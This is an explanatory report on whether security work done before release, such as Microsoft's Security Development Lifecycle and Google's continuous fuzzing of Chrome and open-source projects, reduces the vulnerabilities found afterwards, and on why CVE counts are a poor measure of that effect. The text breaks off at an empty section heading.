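# How far security work before release reduces the vulnerabilities found afterwards

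## What does a count of vulnerabilities measure?

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use to do something the software should not allow, such as reading private files or taking control of a computer. Software companies try to find and prevent these flaws before they release a product, and the largest have spent heavily on this work since the early 2000s. Microsoft made security steps mandatory at every stage of development, Google continuously tests its Chrome browser with automatically generated inputs, and Apple has added successive layers of protection to the iPhone. People have still kept finding vulnerabilities in all of these products after release. How much the early work reduced these later discoveries matters to anyone who sets a security budget, now including developers of artificial intelligence (AI), who must decide how much to spend on attacking their own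 models before release.

Most of the evidence consists of counts, usually of CVEs (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). A CVE is a public identifier, such as CVE-2026-6784, that lets vendors, customers and researchers know they are discussing the same problem. Schloegel, Klischies and colleagues (2025) point out in *Confusing Value with Enumeration* that its designers meant it only for identification. People later began using it as a unit of measurement, which causes trouble.

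### From a mistake in the code to an installed fix

A vulnerability begins when a programmer writes or changes code. It is latent until somebody reports it, which can take many years. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes a flaw that was in Chrome for more than 13 years, and Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* includes one that had been in Firefox for 20.

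*Life of a Security Issue*, a guide for Chromium, the open-source project that Chrome is built on, describes what happens after someone outside the project reports a flaw. The security team checks that the flaw is real and new, rates its severity, identifies the affected versions and assigns a developer. The developer writes a fix and adds it to the main copy of the code, which few people run. The team then decides whether to copy the fix into Stable, the version most people use, or let it arrive with the next regular release. A security team member assigns the CVE only when the fix ships in Stable. Users are still exposed until they restart the browser, and in the meantime attackers can study the published fix to find the flaw.

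The date on a CVE is a poor guide to when the mistake was made. A browser's CVEs from a single year include both errors made the month before and errors made in the 2000s, so only some of them reflect the quality of recent pre-release work.

Security work before release takes several forms. In a design review, engineers look for whole routes of attack before the code is written. Secure coding rules ban constructions that often cause errors. Chrome's developers, for example, are replacing bare memory addresses with a type that also stores the length of the data, so that a program cannot access memory past the end of it. Code analysis examines a program's text without running it. Fuzzing runs the program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see which make it fail. Google finds fuzzing especially good at exposing flaws in how distant parts of the code interact, while Mozilla reports that it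 rarely uncovers ways out of the sandbox, the compartment that confines code from web pages. Experts also audit the code by reading it, and staff hold attack exercises in which they try to break in as an outsider would.

Vendors also pay for mitigations, which make flaws harder to exploit without removing them. A mitigation can prevent a good deal of harm and leave the CVE count unchanged.

A vulnerability caught before release usually leaves no public record. Google says its automatic scanning of code changes stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities from reaching production in May 2026. None of them would appear in a count of flaws in Chrome's stable version. The figure also doesn't show what share of flaws the scanning caught, because Google did not say how many it missed.

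### Flaws, search and reporting

The number of CVEs that a product collects after release depends on how many latent vulnerabilities it contains, how much search power people apply to it, and what the vendor chooses to report. Search power here means the total effort and skill, human and machine, that goes into looking for flaws. A simple model puts the three together:

C = r × N × [1 − (1 − p)^s]

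C is the number of CVEs in a year and N the number of latent vulnerabilities at the start. One unit of search finds any given flaw with probability p, people apply s units, and the vendor publishes r CVEs for each flaw found. Suppose p is 10% and r is 1, and take two invented products:

| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Latent vulnerabilities at the start | 1,000 | 500 |
| Units of search during the year | 1 | 3 |
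| Share of flaws found | 10% | 27.1% |
| CVEs published | 100 | 136 |
| Latent vulnerabilities left | 900 | 364 |

Product B began with half as many flaws and ends the year with well under half, yet its CVE count is 36% higher. A customer who chose by the count would choose the wrong product. Now let B's vendor find 100 of the 136 flaws itself and publish no CVEs for those. B's count falls to 36, and the software is exactly the same. (The model treats every flaw as equally easy to find. Real flaws vary enormously in this respect, which weakens the link between C and N further.)

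Individual researchers can raise or lower a public count of vulnerabilities. Christey and Martin, who each maintained a large vulnerability database, describe in *Buying Into the Bias* (2013) a single researcher whose crude but effective method produced a visible spike in one type of flaw in August 2008. From 2012, a pair of researchers similarly raised the count for one product. A prominent finder of flaws in industrial control systems stopped publishing them to give a new business an advantage, so the public count omitted flaws that were still in the systems.

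### How reporting rules change the number

Large vendors mostly assign the CVE identifiers for flaws in their own products. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the authorised organisation closest to a product, usually its maker, has the first opportunity to assign an identifier. The rules recommend that it do so when it has reasonable evidence of a vulnerability that is public or soon will be. Flaws that can be fixed independently should get separate identifiers, and a vendor in doubt should assign only one, but the rules explicitly leave the number to the vendor's judgment.

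Mozilla uses this latitude to group several bugs under one CVE identifier. Its April advisory for Firefox 150 (Mozilla, 2026) has 43 CVE entries, three of which cover 154, 55 and 107 bugs that Mozilla found internally. If each of the other 40 entries stands for one bug, the release fixed 356 bugs, about eight times the number of CVEs. Counting CVEs also overstates the share of bugs found by outside researchers, because each of their finds normally gets its own identifier.

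Google has changed which Chrome security fixes it lists individually. According to Chromium's *Security Release Management*, every flaw reported by an outsider received a CVE, and from version 27 onward Chrome's release notes concentrated on those flaws. The notes for Chrome 141 (Google, 2025) report 21 security fixes but only 12 CVEs, with a single line covering "various fixes from internal audits, fuzzing and other initiatives". That line was still in the April 2026 notes, which are copied in Mondoo's *CHROME 2026 04 22* (2026). By July, Google said that it documents and discloses every security bug that reaches the Stable channel, whoever found it. The notes for an October update to Chrome 155 (Google, 2026) report 37 fixes and 37 CVEs, 12 of them credited to Google.

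If Google had applied the later practice to Chrome 141, the count could have risen from 12 to as many as 21, or 75%, with no change in the code or in the search. This makes the steep rise in counts during 2026 harder to interpret. SecurityWeek's *Google’s Surge in Chrome Vulnerability Discoveries Likely Driven by AI* reports that entries marked "reported by Google" rose from a handful per advisory in early April to 100 in one advisory on May 5. Better search tools and a decision to list more internal finds would each produce that pattern, and both probably contributed.

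For years, Microsoft fixed some vulnerabilities it had found itself without assigning them CVEs. It confirmed in 2006 that it withheld details of them (Naraine, 2006, *Microsoft Patches*) and later explained the practice (Microsoft, 2011). When an outsider reported a flaw, Microsoft's engineers searched the same component for similar ones, called variants, and fixed them in the same update. The variants got no CVEs because the CVE list was for publicly known vulnerabilities and nobody outside Microsoft had reported them. Another, practical reason was that when an update replaces every unsafe call of a certain kind, nobody knows how many exploitable flaws it has removed.

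Outsiders could find the unlisted variants. In October 2010 a researcher at CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, sent Microsoft one that its engineers had already fixed, though the fix had not yet shipped. Because such variants went unlisted, older Microsoft counts, including those in the well-known comparison of Windows XP with Windows Vista, lean towards vulnerabilities that outsiders found.

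A count also depends on which code one considers part of the product. Microsoft's Edge browser uses Chromium's code and inherits its flaws. Krebs on Security's *A Record-Breaking Patch Tuesday for June 2026* (2026) gives about 200 vulnerabilities for Microsoft's scheduled release that month, excluding 360 browser flaws Microsoft had also patched. Zero Day Initiative's *The July 2026 Security Update Review* (2026) counts 621 for July, excluding about 480 more in the browser, and calls the right way to count "anyone's guess".

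Totals for the whole industry are even less reliable. The CVE list grew by 48,175 entries in 2025, but VulnDB, a commercial database that includes every CVE and many flaws without one, recorded only 44,146 vulnerabilities for the year. Jericho (2026) concludes in *What Do 2025 CVE Numbers Mean?* that at least 4,000 of the new CVEs did not represent distinct vulnerabilities. Some were duplicates that researchers had collected for credit. The Linux kernel team, which has been able to assign CVEs since 2024 and was the third-largest source in 2025, also assigns them to ordinary bugs because it reasons that any bug might turn out to matter for security.

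### Severity and exploitation

A raw count gives the same weight to a flaw that crashes a browser tab and a flaw that lets an attacker take control of the computer. Severity ratings are meant to correct this by estimating the harm an attacker could do, often on a scale from 0 to 10 called CVSS. But these ratings are also biased. Christey and Martin note that analysts tend to give a vaguely described flaw the worst possible score.

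Vendors' own ratings can be just as cautious. Mozilla rated 180 of 271 internally found bugs in Firefox 150 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. It gives the high rating to bugs with certain crash symptoms, generally without testing whether an attacker could exploit them. An attacker usually needs to exploit several such bugs in sequence to get past Firefox's protections and compromise it.

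Attackers exploit far fewer vulnerabilities than either number suggests. Of the 137 vulnerabilities that Microsoft fixed in its scheduled release of May 2026, 30 were critical, and Techzine's *Microsoft patches 137 vulnerabilities and deploys AI scanner* reported no known attacks using any of them. In July Mozilla (2026) fixed two critical Firefox flaws for which working attack code was already public, but knew of no attacks using them. Geer (2019) assumed for the sake of argument that attackers turn 1 vulnerability in 200 into a weapon, reasoning that few people have the skill to do so. AI models have since made that skill less scarce, so the ratio may no longer hold.

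A count of the flaws that attackers are known to have exploited is closer to what customers care about. Under Chromium's *Severity Guidelines*, Chrome's engineers give an exploited flaw top priority whatever its severity rating. But these counts are small and include only attacks that somebody noticed, which limits their use for judging security work before release. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act may improve the record. Since September 11, 2026, it has required manufacturers to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, according to The Next Web (2026).

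### Comparisons that could isolate the early work

To estimate the effect of security work done before release, an analyst needs to compare two bodies of code that received different amounts of it but are otherwise alike. In particular, people must have searched both equally hard for vulnerabilities, and the vendor must have reported the results in the same way.

The most common approach compares successive versions of a product, one from before a change in the development process and one from after. Much else changes between versions. The new one contains much of the old code, along with new features that bring new flaws. Researchers may give it more or less attention, and new mitigations may discourage them by making each flaw less useful. The vendor may also have changed its reporting rules. The analyst should cover the same length of time after each release, then wait equally long before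 taking each count, because databases keep adding old entries. *Vulnerability Counts Are a Moving Target* (Jericho, 2020) reports that VulnDB's total for 2012 grew by 2,034 over the following eight years, to 10,856.

Comparing old and new code within one release removes some of these problems, since one vendor's reporting rules cover both. The analyst traces each flaw to the change that introduced it. The main confounder is age, because people have searched the old code for years and removed the easy flaws, so it can look cleaner than new code that was written with more care. Comparing flaws per line at the same age helps if the search was equally intense in both periods, but it seldom was. Tracing can also mislead because, as Google observes, a small change in one place can make sound code elsewhere vulnerable. It is then unclear whether the flaw belongs to the change or to the code it affected.

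The most informative design compares components that received a treatment, such as fuzzing or a rewrite in a safer language, with components that did not, over the same period. Changes in search tools and reporting rules then affect both groups. But engineers do not pick components at random. Chrome's team rewrites the parts with the densest history of bugs, so a treated component may improve a great deal and still look worse than untreated ones. Its count may also fall only because the team picked it after an unusually bad year. Tracking both groups from well before the treatment guards against both errors. Fuzzing also finds vulnerabilities itself, so a component's count tends to rise in the first months after fuzzing begins. If a study ended then, its results would make fuzzing appear to have made the code worse.

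## Did Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle reduce later vulnerabilities?

Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle (SDL) is a set of mandatory security steps for each stage of building a product. To show that it works, Microsoft has mostly compared successive versions of its software. The later versions had far fewer vulnerabilities in the months after release, but much else had changed between versions. The best evidence that the SDL helped comes from outsiders who tested old and new versions of Microsoft Office in the same way.

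### From a halt in development to a standing rule

In January 2002 Bill Gates emailed Microsoft's staff to call for fundamental improvements in the security and reliability of the company's software, an effort Microsoft named Trustworthy Computing. Enterprise Systems Journal's *Nearly One Year Later, Trustworthy Computing a Work in Progress* (2003) reports that most developers took a month-long course in secure programming while work on Windows Server 2003 nearly stopped. Microsoft's *When It Comes to Protection from Vulnerabilities, Process Trumps “Many Eyes”* puts the cost of training more than 13,000 Windows employees at over $200 million, or roughly $15,000 each. The effort also led to a line-by-line security review of Windows Server 2003.

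Engineers called these intensive periods security pushes. Steve Lipner and Michael Howard, who helped run the programme, explain in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (2005) that several products were nearly finished when the effort began, so reviews and tests that belonged throughout a project had to fit into a short period near its end. Microsoft then spread the work over the whole of development and launched the SDL in July 2004 (Lipner, *A Decade of SDL*, Microsoft). The SDL became mandatory for software that handles personal information, connects to a network or is meant for use in organisations. Howard said this covered about 90% of the products Microsoft shipped (Naraine, *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules*, 2005). Stand-alone games for young children were exempt.

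Each step targets different mistakes:

| Step | What Microsoft's staff do | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Engineers take a security course every year | Errors that engineers would not recognise as security problems |
| Threat modelling | Designers list what an attacker might want from each component and how the attacker could reach it | Missing protections and needlessly exposed features |
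| Coding standards | Programmers avoid banned functions, such as older ones that copy text without checking that it fits | Buffer overruns, in which data spills past the memory set aside for it |
| Code analysis | Programmers run scanning tools on the program's text | Buffer overruns, arithmetic that exceeds the largest number a variable can hold, and use of memory before anything has been stored there |
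| Fuzzing | Testers feed the program malformed files and network messages | Errors in code that reads outside data |
| Code review | Trained developers read the riskiest code, including old code carried over from earlier versions | Errors that the tools miss |
| Final Security Review | A central team examines the product two to six months before completion | Bugs wrongly dismissed as harmless, and flaws like those recently reported in similar software |
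| Response | Staff trace each vulnerability reported after release to its cause | Related flaws, and repeats of the same mistake |

Microsoft's security team ranked threat modelling first among these steps. Lipner and Howard acknowledge that this was the team's opinion. Bug counts understate the value of threat modelling because much of its benefit is in preventing flaws from being written. The team thought penetration testing, in which experts try to break into a nearly finished product, was much less useful for finding and fixing flaws. They used it to judge whether the earlier work had succeeded. If the testers found many flaws, the product team was to repeat the earlier steps, since fixing only those flaws would leave others like them.

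### The server products

Windows Server 2003 was the first version of Windows to go through most of the SDL's steps, and Microsoft compared it with Windows 2000, which had gone through none. Comparisons usually counted security bulletins, which are notices that accompany an update and can each cover several vulnerabilities. Naraine reports 62 bulletins for Windows 2000 and 24 for Windows Server 2003, a fall of 61%. Lipner and Howard's comparison covers the year after each release and counts only bulletins rated critical or important.

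Microsoft had earlier counted 40 and 9 critical or important bulletins in the first 320 days, a fall of 78%. The two pairs of figures are hard to reconcile. If both covered the same kind of bulletin, Microsoft would have had to issue 15 more for Windows Server 2003 in the last 45 days of its first year, yet it issued only 45 for all its products in the whole of 2004. One pair may count individual vulnerabilities. In an interview published by Microsoft, Howard gave a 63% first-year fall in vulnerabilities, which is close to the fall in Naraine's figures. The fall was therefore probably more than 60%, but the exact number is uncertain.

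The severity ratings also add some uncertainty. Microsoft did not yet have its four-level severity scale when Windows 2000 came out, so its staff later re-rated the old bulletins, as Howard explains in Microsoft's *An Update on the Windows Server 2003 Vulnerability Count* (2004). A fair comparison required this, but it meant that Microsoft's own employees decided which old bulletins counted.

Microsoft also held security pushes for SQL Server 2000, its database, and Exchange 2000, its mail server, and released the results in service packs, which are large collections of fixes for products already on sale. Lipner and Howard counted bulletins over equal periods before and after each service pack, 24 months on each side for SQL Server and 18 for Exchange, and report fewer afterwards for both products. (Naraine's article gives the Windows figures for these products too, which is almost certainly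 a mistake.) Most of the code stayed the same, so other changes to the product are less likely to explain the difference than in a comparison of two versions of Windows. But the second period came later in each product's life, after researchers had found some of the easier flaws, so the count might have fallen somewhat without a push.

The web server in Windows Server 2003 did especially well, with only one security bulletin in two years, for a component that Microsoft no longer installed by default. Turning off features that most customers don't need is one of the easiest measures in the SDL, and it protects those customers even if the features' code hasn't improved.

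Lipner and Howard called it "premature" to make conclusive claims from so few cases. The number of Microsoft bulletins for all products also fell, from 72 in 2002 to 51 in 2003 and 45 in 2004. Some of that fall may have come from combining several fixes in one bulletin, which became easier in October 2003, when the company began releasing most updates once a month.

### Windows Vista against Windows XP

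Microsoft released Vista to businesses in November 2006, and it was the first version of Windows to go through the whole SDL. Jeff Jones, a Microsoft security strategist, compared its first year with that of Windows XP, which came out in October 2001. According to ITBusiness.ca, Microsoft fixed 36 vulnerabilities in Vista during its first year and left 30 publicly known ones unfixed, compared with 65 and 54 for XP.

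Those two numbers add up to 119 for XP, but Computerworld reported 129. In *Windows Vista Security One Year Later*, Austin Wilson, a director in Microsoft's Windows group, put the number fixed at 68, which would make the total 122. Softpedia's *The Ultimate Reason to Upgrade to Vista* quotes Jones's statement in the report that Microsoft fixed "a total of 65 vulnerabilities" in XP, and Neowin's *Windows Vista One Year Vulnerability Report* reproduces the report's table of highlights, which has the same number. The correct total is therefore 119, and Vista's 66 is 45% lower.

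Jones had already published reports at 90 days, which Computerworld's *Microsoft gives Vista security an A-plus* covered, and at six months, which Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft: Vista Has Fewest Vulnerabilities at 6-Month Mark* describes. Put side by side, the three reports show Vista's advantage shrinking:

| Time since release | Fixed in Vista | Fixed in XP | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
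| 90 days | 1 | 14 | 93% fewer |
| 6 months | 12 | 36 | 67% fewer |
| 1 year | 36 | 65 | 45% fewer |

Subtracting the second row from the third gives 24 fixes for Vista and 29 for XP in the second half of the year, a difference of only 17%. Vista's lead also shrinks when publicly known but unfixed flaws are included, from 72% at 90 days to 45% at one year. The numbers are small, and Jones may have revised earlier counts. Still, a customer who read only the 90-day report would have greatly overestimated the improvement.

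Michael Cherry, an analyst at Directions on Microsoft, told Redmond Channel Partner that he was not convinced enough people were looking at Vista yet. *Windows Vista Deemed 'Most Secure'* (Claburn, 2008) reports that Dave Marcus of the security company McAfee made the same point after a year, saying that most businesses and consumers had not installed Vista. Wilson replied that Microsoft had shipped 100 million copies and that researchers had been looking for holes since the company handed out test versions at the Black Hat security conference in 2006.

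Wilson's second argument is better, because copies in shops or with ordinary customers add little to the search for vulnerabilities. But if researchers had studied Vista as intensively from the start as they did later, its early vulnerability count should not have been so low relative to XP's.

Jones also argued in Microsoft's *Windows Vista - 6 Month Vulnerability Report* that the results were "even more positive" if Windows attracted more scrutiny than other systems. That supports his comparisons between Vista and the Linux or Apple systems of the time, but those comparisons have a worse problem, because nearly all flaws in Linux components become public, while Microsoft left some of its own unlisted. The scrutiny argument doesn't support his comparison with XP, which was also Windows.

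Differences in how researchers searched for flaws could also have made Vista look worse than it was. They had better tools in 2007 than in 2002. The Register's *Flaw finders lay siege to Microsoft Office* (2006) describes people using fuzzers to find many bugs in Microsoft's products. An hour spent on Vista may therefore have turned up more flaws than an hour spent on XP five years earlier. Nobody measured the hours spent or the effect of the tools, so it is unclear whether the overall bias favours Vista or XP.

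### What else changed between the versions

Vista reused much of XP's code, including fixes Microsoft had made to it over five years. Many of those fixes were for flaws that outsiders had reported. Some of Vista's advantage over XP therefore came from discoveries made after XP's release and would have existed without the SDL.

Microsoft also fixed variants without assigning them CVEs, which makes the public count harder to interpret. If its engineers became more thorough at finding these variants, outsiders would have had fewer flaws left to find, and the public count would have fallen. Customers would have benefited, but because of work done after release.

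A commenter on Wilson's post proposed a better test, comparing Vista with a fully updated XP over the same 12 months. Researchers would then have had the same tools for both, and XP would have had its five years of fixes. The commenter guessed that very few flaws affected XP alone. The only hint of the answer in Wilson's post is that XP needed updates in three months of Vista's first year when Vista did not.

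Lipner later gave a figure that comes closer to such a test. According to Dark Reading's *Financial Services Industry Employs Microsoft SDL In New Secure Software Model*, exploitable vulnerabilities fell by 30% over 18 months when he compared the newest versions of Microsoft's products with all supported versions. That is much less than the falls in the first-year comparisons, and it includes the effect of new mitigations, which also lower the number of exploitable flaws.

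Vista's new mitigations included User Account Control, which let people work without full administrative rights, so an attacker who took over a program gained less. Another, Protected Mode, stopped Internet Explorer from altering most files on the computer. Wilson counts 12 of the first 23 Vista bulletins that described a lower impact for users without administrative rights. One flaw was rated critical on XP but only important on Vista because of Protected Mode. A fall in critical flaws can therefore reflect better containment as much as better code. According to Claburn, Eric Schultze of the software company Shavlik objected that Wilson had left out the patches that were more severe on Vista than on XP.

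Wilson also cited 60% fewer malware infections on Vista than on XP with Service Pack 2 from January to June 2007. The comparison covers the same months for both systems, and infections are closer to what customers care about than a count of flaws. But people who bought a new computer in early 2007 probably differed from those who kept an old one, and much malware relies on users to install it rather than on a vulnerability.

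Of Jones's figures, the number of days on which Microsoft released updates, 9 for Vista against 26 for XP, is the weakest evidence of the SDL's effect, because XP's first year came before the monthly schedule. The number of bulletins fell by 43%, from 30 to 17, while the number of days fell by 65%. Customers still saved money. A customer quoted in Microsoft's *Vista Vulnerability report published for Year 1* put the cost of each round of updates at £30,000, which the blogger used to calculate a saving of £480,000 a year. Much of that saving would have come from the monthly schedule.

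### Searching the old and new versions equally hard

In 2011 Kaminsky, Adam Cecchetti and Mike Eddington avoided most of these problems by searching for vulnerabilities themselves. *Fuzzmarking* (Kaminsky, 2011) describes how they fuzzed the 2003, 2007 and 2010 generations of Microsoft Office and of OpenOffice, a free alternative, as well as several programs that read PDF files. The tests caused 175,334 crashes. In *A Decade of SDL*, Lipner cites their finding of 126 exploitable or probably exploitable vulnerabilities in Office 2003 and 7 in Office 2010, a fall of 94%.

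The researchers applied the same kind of search to each version, so neither changes in outside attention nor Microsoft's reporting rules could have produced the difference. Will Dormann of CERT independently found a similarly sharp fall, to a level below OpenOffice's, according to Linux Today's *Vulnerabilities in Microsoft Office and OpenOffice compared*.

The result is limited, however, because Microsoft had already been running almost the same test itself. The SDL required a run of half a million fuzzing inputs without a failure before a product could ship, according to *Under The Kimono Of Office Security Engineering* (2010), a talk by engineers who worked on Office. Microsoft's *Improvements in Office Security* (2008) says that the Office team was by then running about half a million every weekend, and that it had already fuzzed the next version four times as much as Office 2007. Slashdot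 (2010) quotes Tom Gallagher of Microsoft as saying that the team had found about 1,800 bugs by fuzzing, which it fixed before Office 2010 shipped. An outside fuzzer would naturally find little afterwards, and the experiment can't show whether Microsoft made similar progress on flaws that fuzzing rarely exposes, such as design errors.

The test also doesn't separate the SDL's effect from improvements elsewhere in the industry. Kaminsky saw crash rates fall just as steeply in PDF software, most of it from companies with their own development processes. The test supports a more general conclusion, that vendors who searched hard for this type of flaw before release left far fewer of them.

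A few years earlier, the public count of flaws had given almost the opposite impression, that Office was getting worse, while its developers were removing flaws in large numbers. By July 2006 Microsoft had disclosed at least 24 Office flaws reported by outside researchers, six times as many as in all of 2005, according to The Register. Researchers had moved to Office partly because Windows had become harder to attack. Microsoft also added to the count by issuing updates for flaws that its engineers found while fuzzing Office 2007 and that were also in the versions on sale, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Office Under Siege*.

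Heavy fuzzing still missed some vulnerabilities. After one was found in Word 2010, Microsoft's *More about the Office file validation backport plan* (2010) called file fuzzing "a good but imperfect testing technique" and said it needed to improve for the next version.

### What the fuzzers missed

Microsoft was already working on an alternative to ordinary fuzzing. The ordinary method, called blackbox fuzzing, changes valid files at random without using any information about the program that will read them. Bounimova, Godefroid and Molnar show why this misses flaws in *Billions and Billions of Constraints*. If a program takes any 32-bit number, adds 3, and fails when the result is 13, a random guess triggers the failure once in about 4.3 billion attempts.

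Their tool, SAGE, is a whitebox fuzzer, meaning that it follows what the program does with its input. In this example it works as follows:

1. SAGE runs the program with an ordinary input, say x = 0. The program does not fail.
2. It records the condition that kept the program on the safe path, x + 3 ≠ 13.
3. It reverses the condition to x + 3 = 13 and passes this to a solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of equations.
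4. The solver returns x = 10, and SAGE tries that as the next input.

One run of a large Office application on a 47-kilobyte file produced 25,958 such conditions, and SAGE reversed them one at a time to obtain 2,980 new test files. SAGE cannot cover every path because there are too many and the solver sometimes fails.

The fuzzer SAGE found about a third of all the bugs that file fuzzing uncovered during the development of Windows 7. The figure covers only bugs found by fuzzing the code that reads files, not all bugs, as is sometimes claimed, and some of those bugs were not vulnerabilities. It still indicates how much the earlier steps missed, because Microsoft's testers usually ran SAGE last, after code analysis and blackbox fuzzing. Nobody knows how many bugs all of these methods missed.

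Vista shipped with a flaw in its code for animated mouse cursors despite going through the whole SDL. A researcher at the company Determina reported the flaw in December 2006, and Microsoft released an emergency fix in April 2007, after attackers had begun exploiting the flaw. Microsoft's testers had fuzzed this code extensively, and its analysis tools could not have found the flaw without raising too many false alarms. *SAGE* describes how SAGE's developers later ran their tool on the same code, starting from an arbitrarily chosen valid cursor file. After 7 hours and 36 minutes on a single processor core, the tool produced a file that triggered the flaw.

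SAGE's developers say it saved Microsoft millions of dollars by avoiding the need for security updates. That assumes outsiders would otherwise have found and reported a fair number of the same bugs. This is reasonable for flaws like the one in the cursor code, but the developers offer no comparison with similar code that SAGE had not examined.

### Did the gain last?

In March 2011, Microsoft published a review of the SDL's progress from 2004 to 2010. By then it was judging the programme by more than the number of flaws. A major part of the report dealt with mitigations, according to Threatpost's *Microsoft Cites Progress in SDL Report, Advocates More Adoption of ASLR, DEP*. DEP stops a program from running data as if it were code, and ASLR moves code to unpredictable places in memory so that attackers can't easily find it. Microsoft complained that too few applications and browser plug-ins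 used such protections, according to Schwartz (2011) in *Microsoft Blames Poor Development Practices For Security Risks*.

One specialist wrote on a mailing list that neither the number nor the types of Microsoft's vulnerabilities seemed to have changed much. Christey (2011), in *Re: Microsoft SDL report card*, answered that the types had changed, but that Microsoft's advisories obscured this by using vague terms such as "memory corruption" for many different errors. Christey wrote that the company was now mostly dealing with subtler mistakes, such as using memory before the program had filled it. If Christey was right, the SDL had done well against the classic errors that its tools targeted, and researchers had moved on to those that remained.

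Vulnerability disclosures fell across the industry in the second half of 2010, according to Enterprise Systems Journal's *Security Vulnerabilities Down but Still Strong* (2011), which drew on Microsoft's own data. This makes it harder to credit the SDL with the fall in Microsoft's numbers. If companies without an SDL also had fewer disclosures, part of Microsoft's decline may have had a common cause, such as researchers publishing less. However, Secunia (2010), a company that tracked vulnerabilities, concluded from its own data for the five years to mid-2010 that the industry still could not produce software with substantially fewer flaws, despite considerable spending on security.

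Whatever its cause, the decline did not last. No single data series covers 2002 to 2025, because Microsoft stopped issuing bulletins in 2017 and has since listed vulnerabilities individually. By most counts, though, its yearly total passed 1,000 CVEs in 2020 and was above that level again in 2024 and 2025. In October 2025 Microsoft fixed 175 vulnerabilities in one scheduled release, a record at the time, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft patches record 200-plus vulnerabilities as AI accelerates bug discovery* (2026). By June 2026 its total for the year had exceeded that for all of 2018.

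This could happen even if the SDL still works, because Microsoft now maintains many more products than it did in 2004, and far more people and machines search them. The model in the previous section shows how easily more searching can hide an improvement. Suppose again that one unit of search has a 10% chance of finding any given flaw. If a vendor halves the number of latent vulnerabilities, outsiders must find 20% of them, instead of 10%, to keep the public count where it was. That takes about 2.1 units of search, so the count won't fall if search power slightly more than doubles.

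Search power has surely grown by much more than that over two decades. The rise in Microsoft's totals is therefore compatible with either a large, lasting reduction in flaws per product or a small one that faded. Repeating an experiment like Kaminsky's on each new version, with search methods the vendor had not already used, could show which occurred.

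## How much does Google's continuous fuzzing catch before release?

Google updates Chrome every few weeks, so it fuzzes the browser continuously, whereas Microsoft's Office team had years between versions and fuzzed each one heavily before shipping it. Google also offers continuous fuzzing to open-source projects. This catches many new flaws within days, but nobody knows what share of all new flaws it catches, because nobody can count those it misses. Some vulnerabilities have survived years of fuzzing.

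### How a coverage-guided fuzzer works

Most modern fuzzers are coverage-guided. They record which parts of a program each input causes to run, known as its coverage, and build on inputs that reach new parts. Ding and Le Goues, in *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs*, describe the procedure as a loop:

1. A developer supplies some seed inputs, such as a few valid image files.
2. The fuzzer picks an input from its pool and mutates it, for example by flipping a bit.
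3. It runs the program on the mutated input and records which code ran.
4. If the program fails, the fuzzer reports the failure and the input that caused it.
5. If the program doesn't fail but runs code that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer adds the new input to its pool.
6. The fuzzer returns to step 2 until its time runs out.

Step 5 greatly reduces the number of guesses needed. Suppose a program rejects any file that doesn't begin with four particular bytes, and checks them one at a time. Random guessing would take about 4.3 billion attempts, as in the example for Microsoft's SAGE. When a coverage-guided fuzzer gets the first byte right, the program goes on to check the second, so the fuzzer keeps that file and builds on it. If it always changed the byte being checked, it would need about 256 attempts for each one, or roughly 1,000 in all.

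Many memory errors do not crash the program. For example, a program that reads one byte too many will often keep running. Developers therefore build the test version with sanitizers, which add checks that stop the program when an error occurs. AddressSanitizer detects access to memory the program should not touch, MemorySanitizer detects the use of memory before the program has stored anything there, and another sanitizer looks for faulty arithmetic.

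A fuzzer produces only a string of bytes, so it needs a small program, called a fuzz target or harness, to turn the bytes into a suitable form and pass them to the code under test. *An Empirical Study of Fuzz Harness Degradation* (Görz, Schilling and colleagues, 2025) reports that people still write most of these programs by hand. The fuzzer can't test code that no fuzz target reaches, however long it runs.

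### Testing every new version

Google built ClusterFuzz to fuzz Chrome. Chromium Blog's *Fuzzing for Security* (2012) describes several hundred virtual machines that ran about 6,000 copies of the browser at once and tried about 50 million inputs a day. ClusterFuzz always tested the latest working version. It also did most of the work after a crash. It cut a failing file of several hundred kilobytes down to the few parts that triggered the crash, traced the failure to a range of code changes, and retested the file on later versions to check the fix.

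In 2016 Google opened this system to other software as OSS-Fuzz, a free service for important open-source projects. Chrome benefits too, since Google ships about 1,700 outside components in Chrome and related products. *Raise or Check?* (Kato, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) reports that OSS-Fuzz covered 1,320 projects in August 2025 and by default built each one once a day. To find the change that introduced a bug, ClusterFuzz starts with an old version that handles the failing input correctly and a newer one that does not. It tests the version halfway between them and keeps halving the range, so searching 1,000 changes takes about ten tests.

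When OSS-Fuzz finds a bug, it sends the developers a private report. The report becomes public 90 days after discovery or 30 days after a fix, whichever comes first. By May 2025 the service had helped projects fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 other bugs, according to Görz and colleagues.

### Two figures that are easy to misread

ClusterFuzz found 95 vulnerabilities in Chrome between the end of 2011 and April 2012, and Google fixed 44 of them, or 46%, before they reached a stable release. The 46% covers only vulnerabilities that ClusterFuzz found, so it isn't the share of all Chrome's vulnerabilities caught before release. If ClusterFuzz missed another 105, it caught 44 out of 200 before release, or 22%, and if it missed 405, it caught about 9%.

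The 46% may also understate how well ClusterFuzz did with new code. It was searching years of old code for the first time, and it could not catch a flaw before release if the flaw was already in users' browsers when it started. Google didn't publish the vulnerabilities' ages, but if 40 of the other 51 were this old, ClusterFuzz caught 44 of the 55 newer ones it found, or 80%, before release.

The other figure comes from *Regression Greybox Fuzzing* (Zhu and Böhme, 2021), which classed 77% of about 23,000 bugs reported by OSS-Fuzz as regressions, meaning flaws that a recent change had introduced. This describes where the discovered bugs came from. A fuzzer could produce the same percentage even if it missed nine out of ten regressions or found them all after release.

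The percentage also depends on how long OSS-Fuzz has tested a project. Only 20% of first reports were regressions, but the share rose to 92% after a few hundred reports, by which time the fuzzer had found most of the old bugs it could detect.

### Five days or 324 days?

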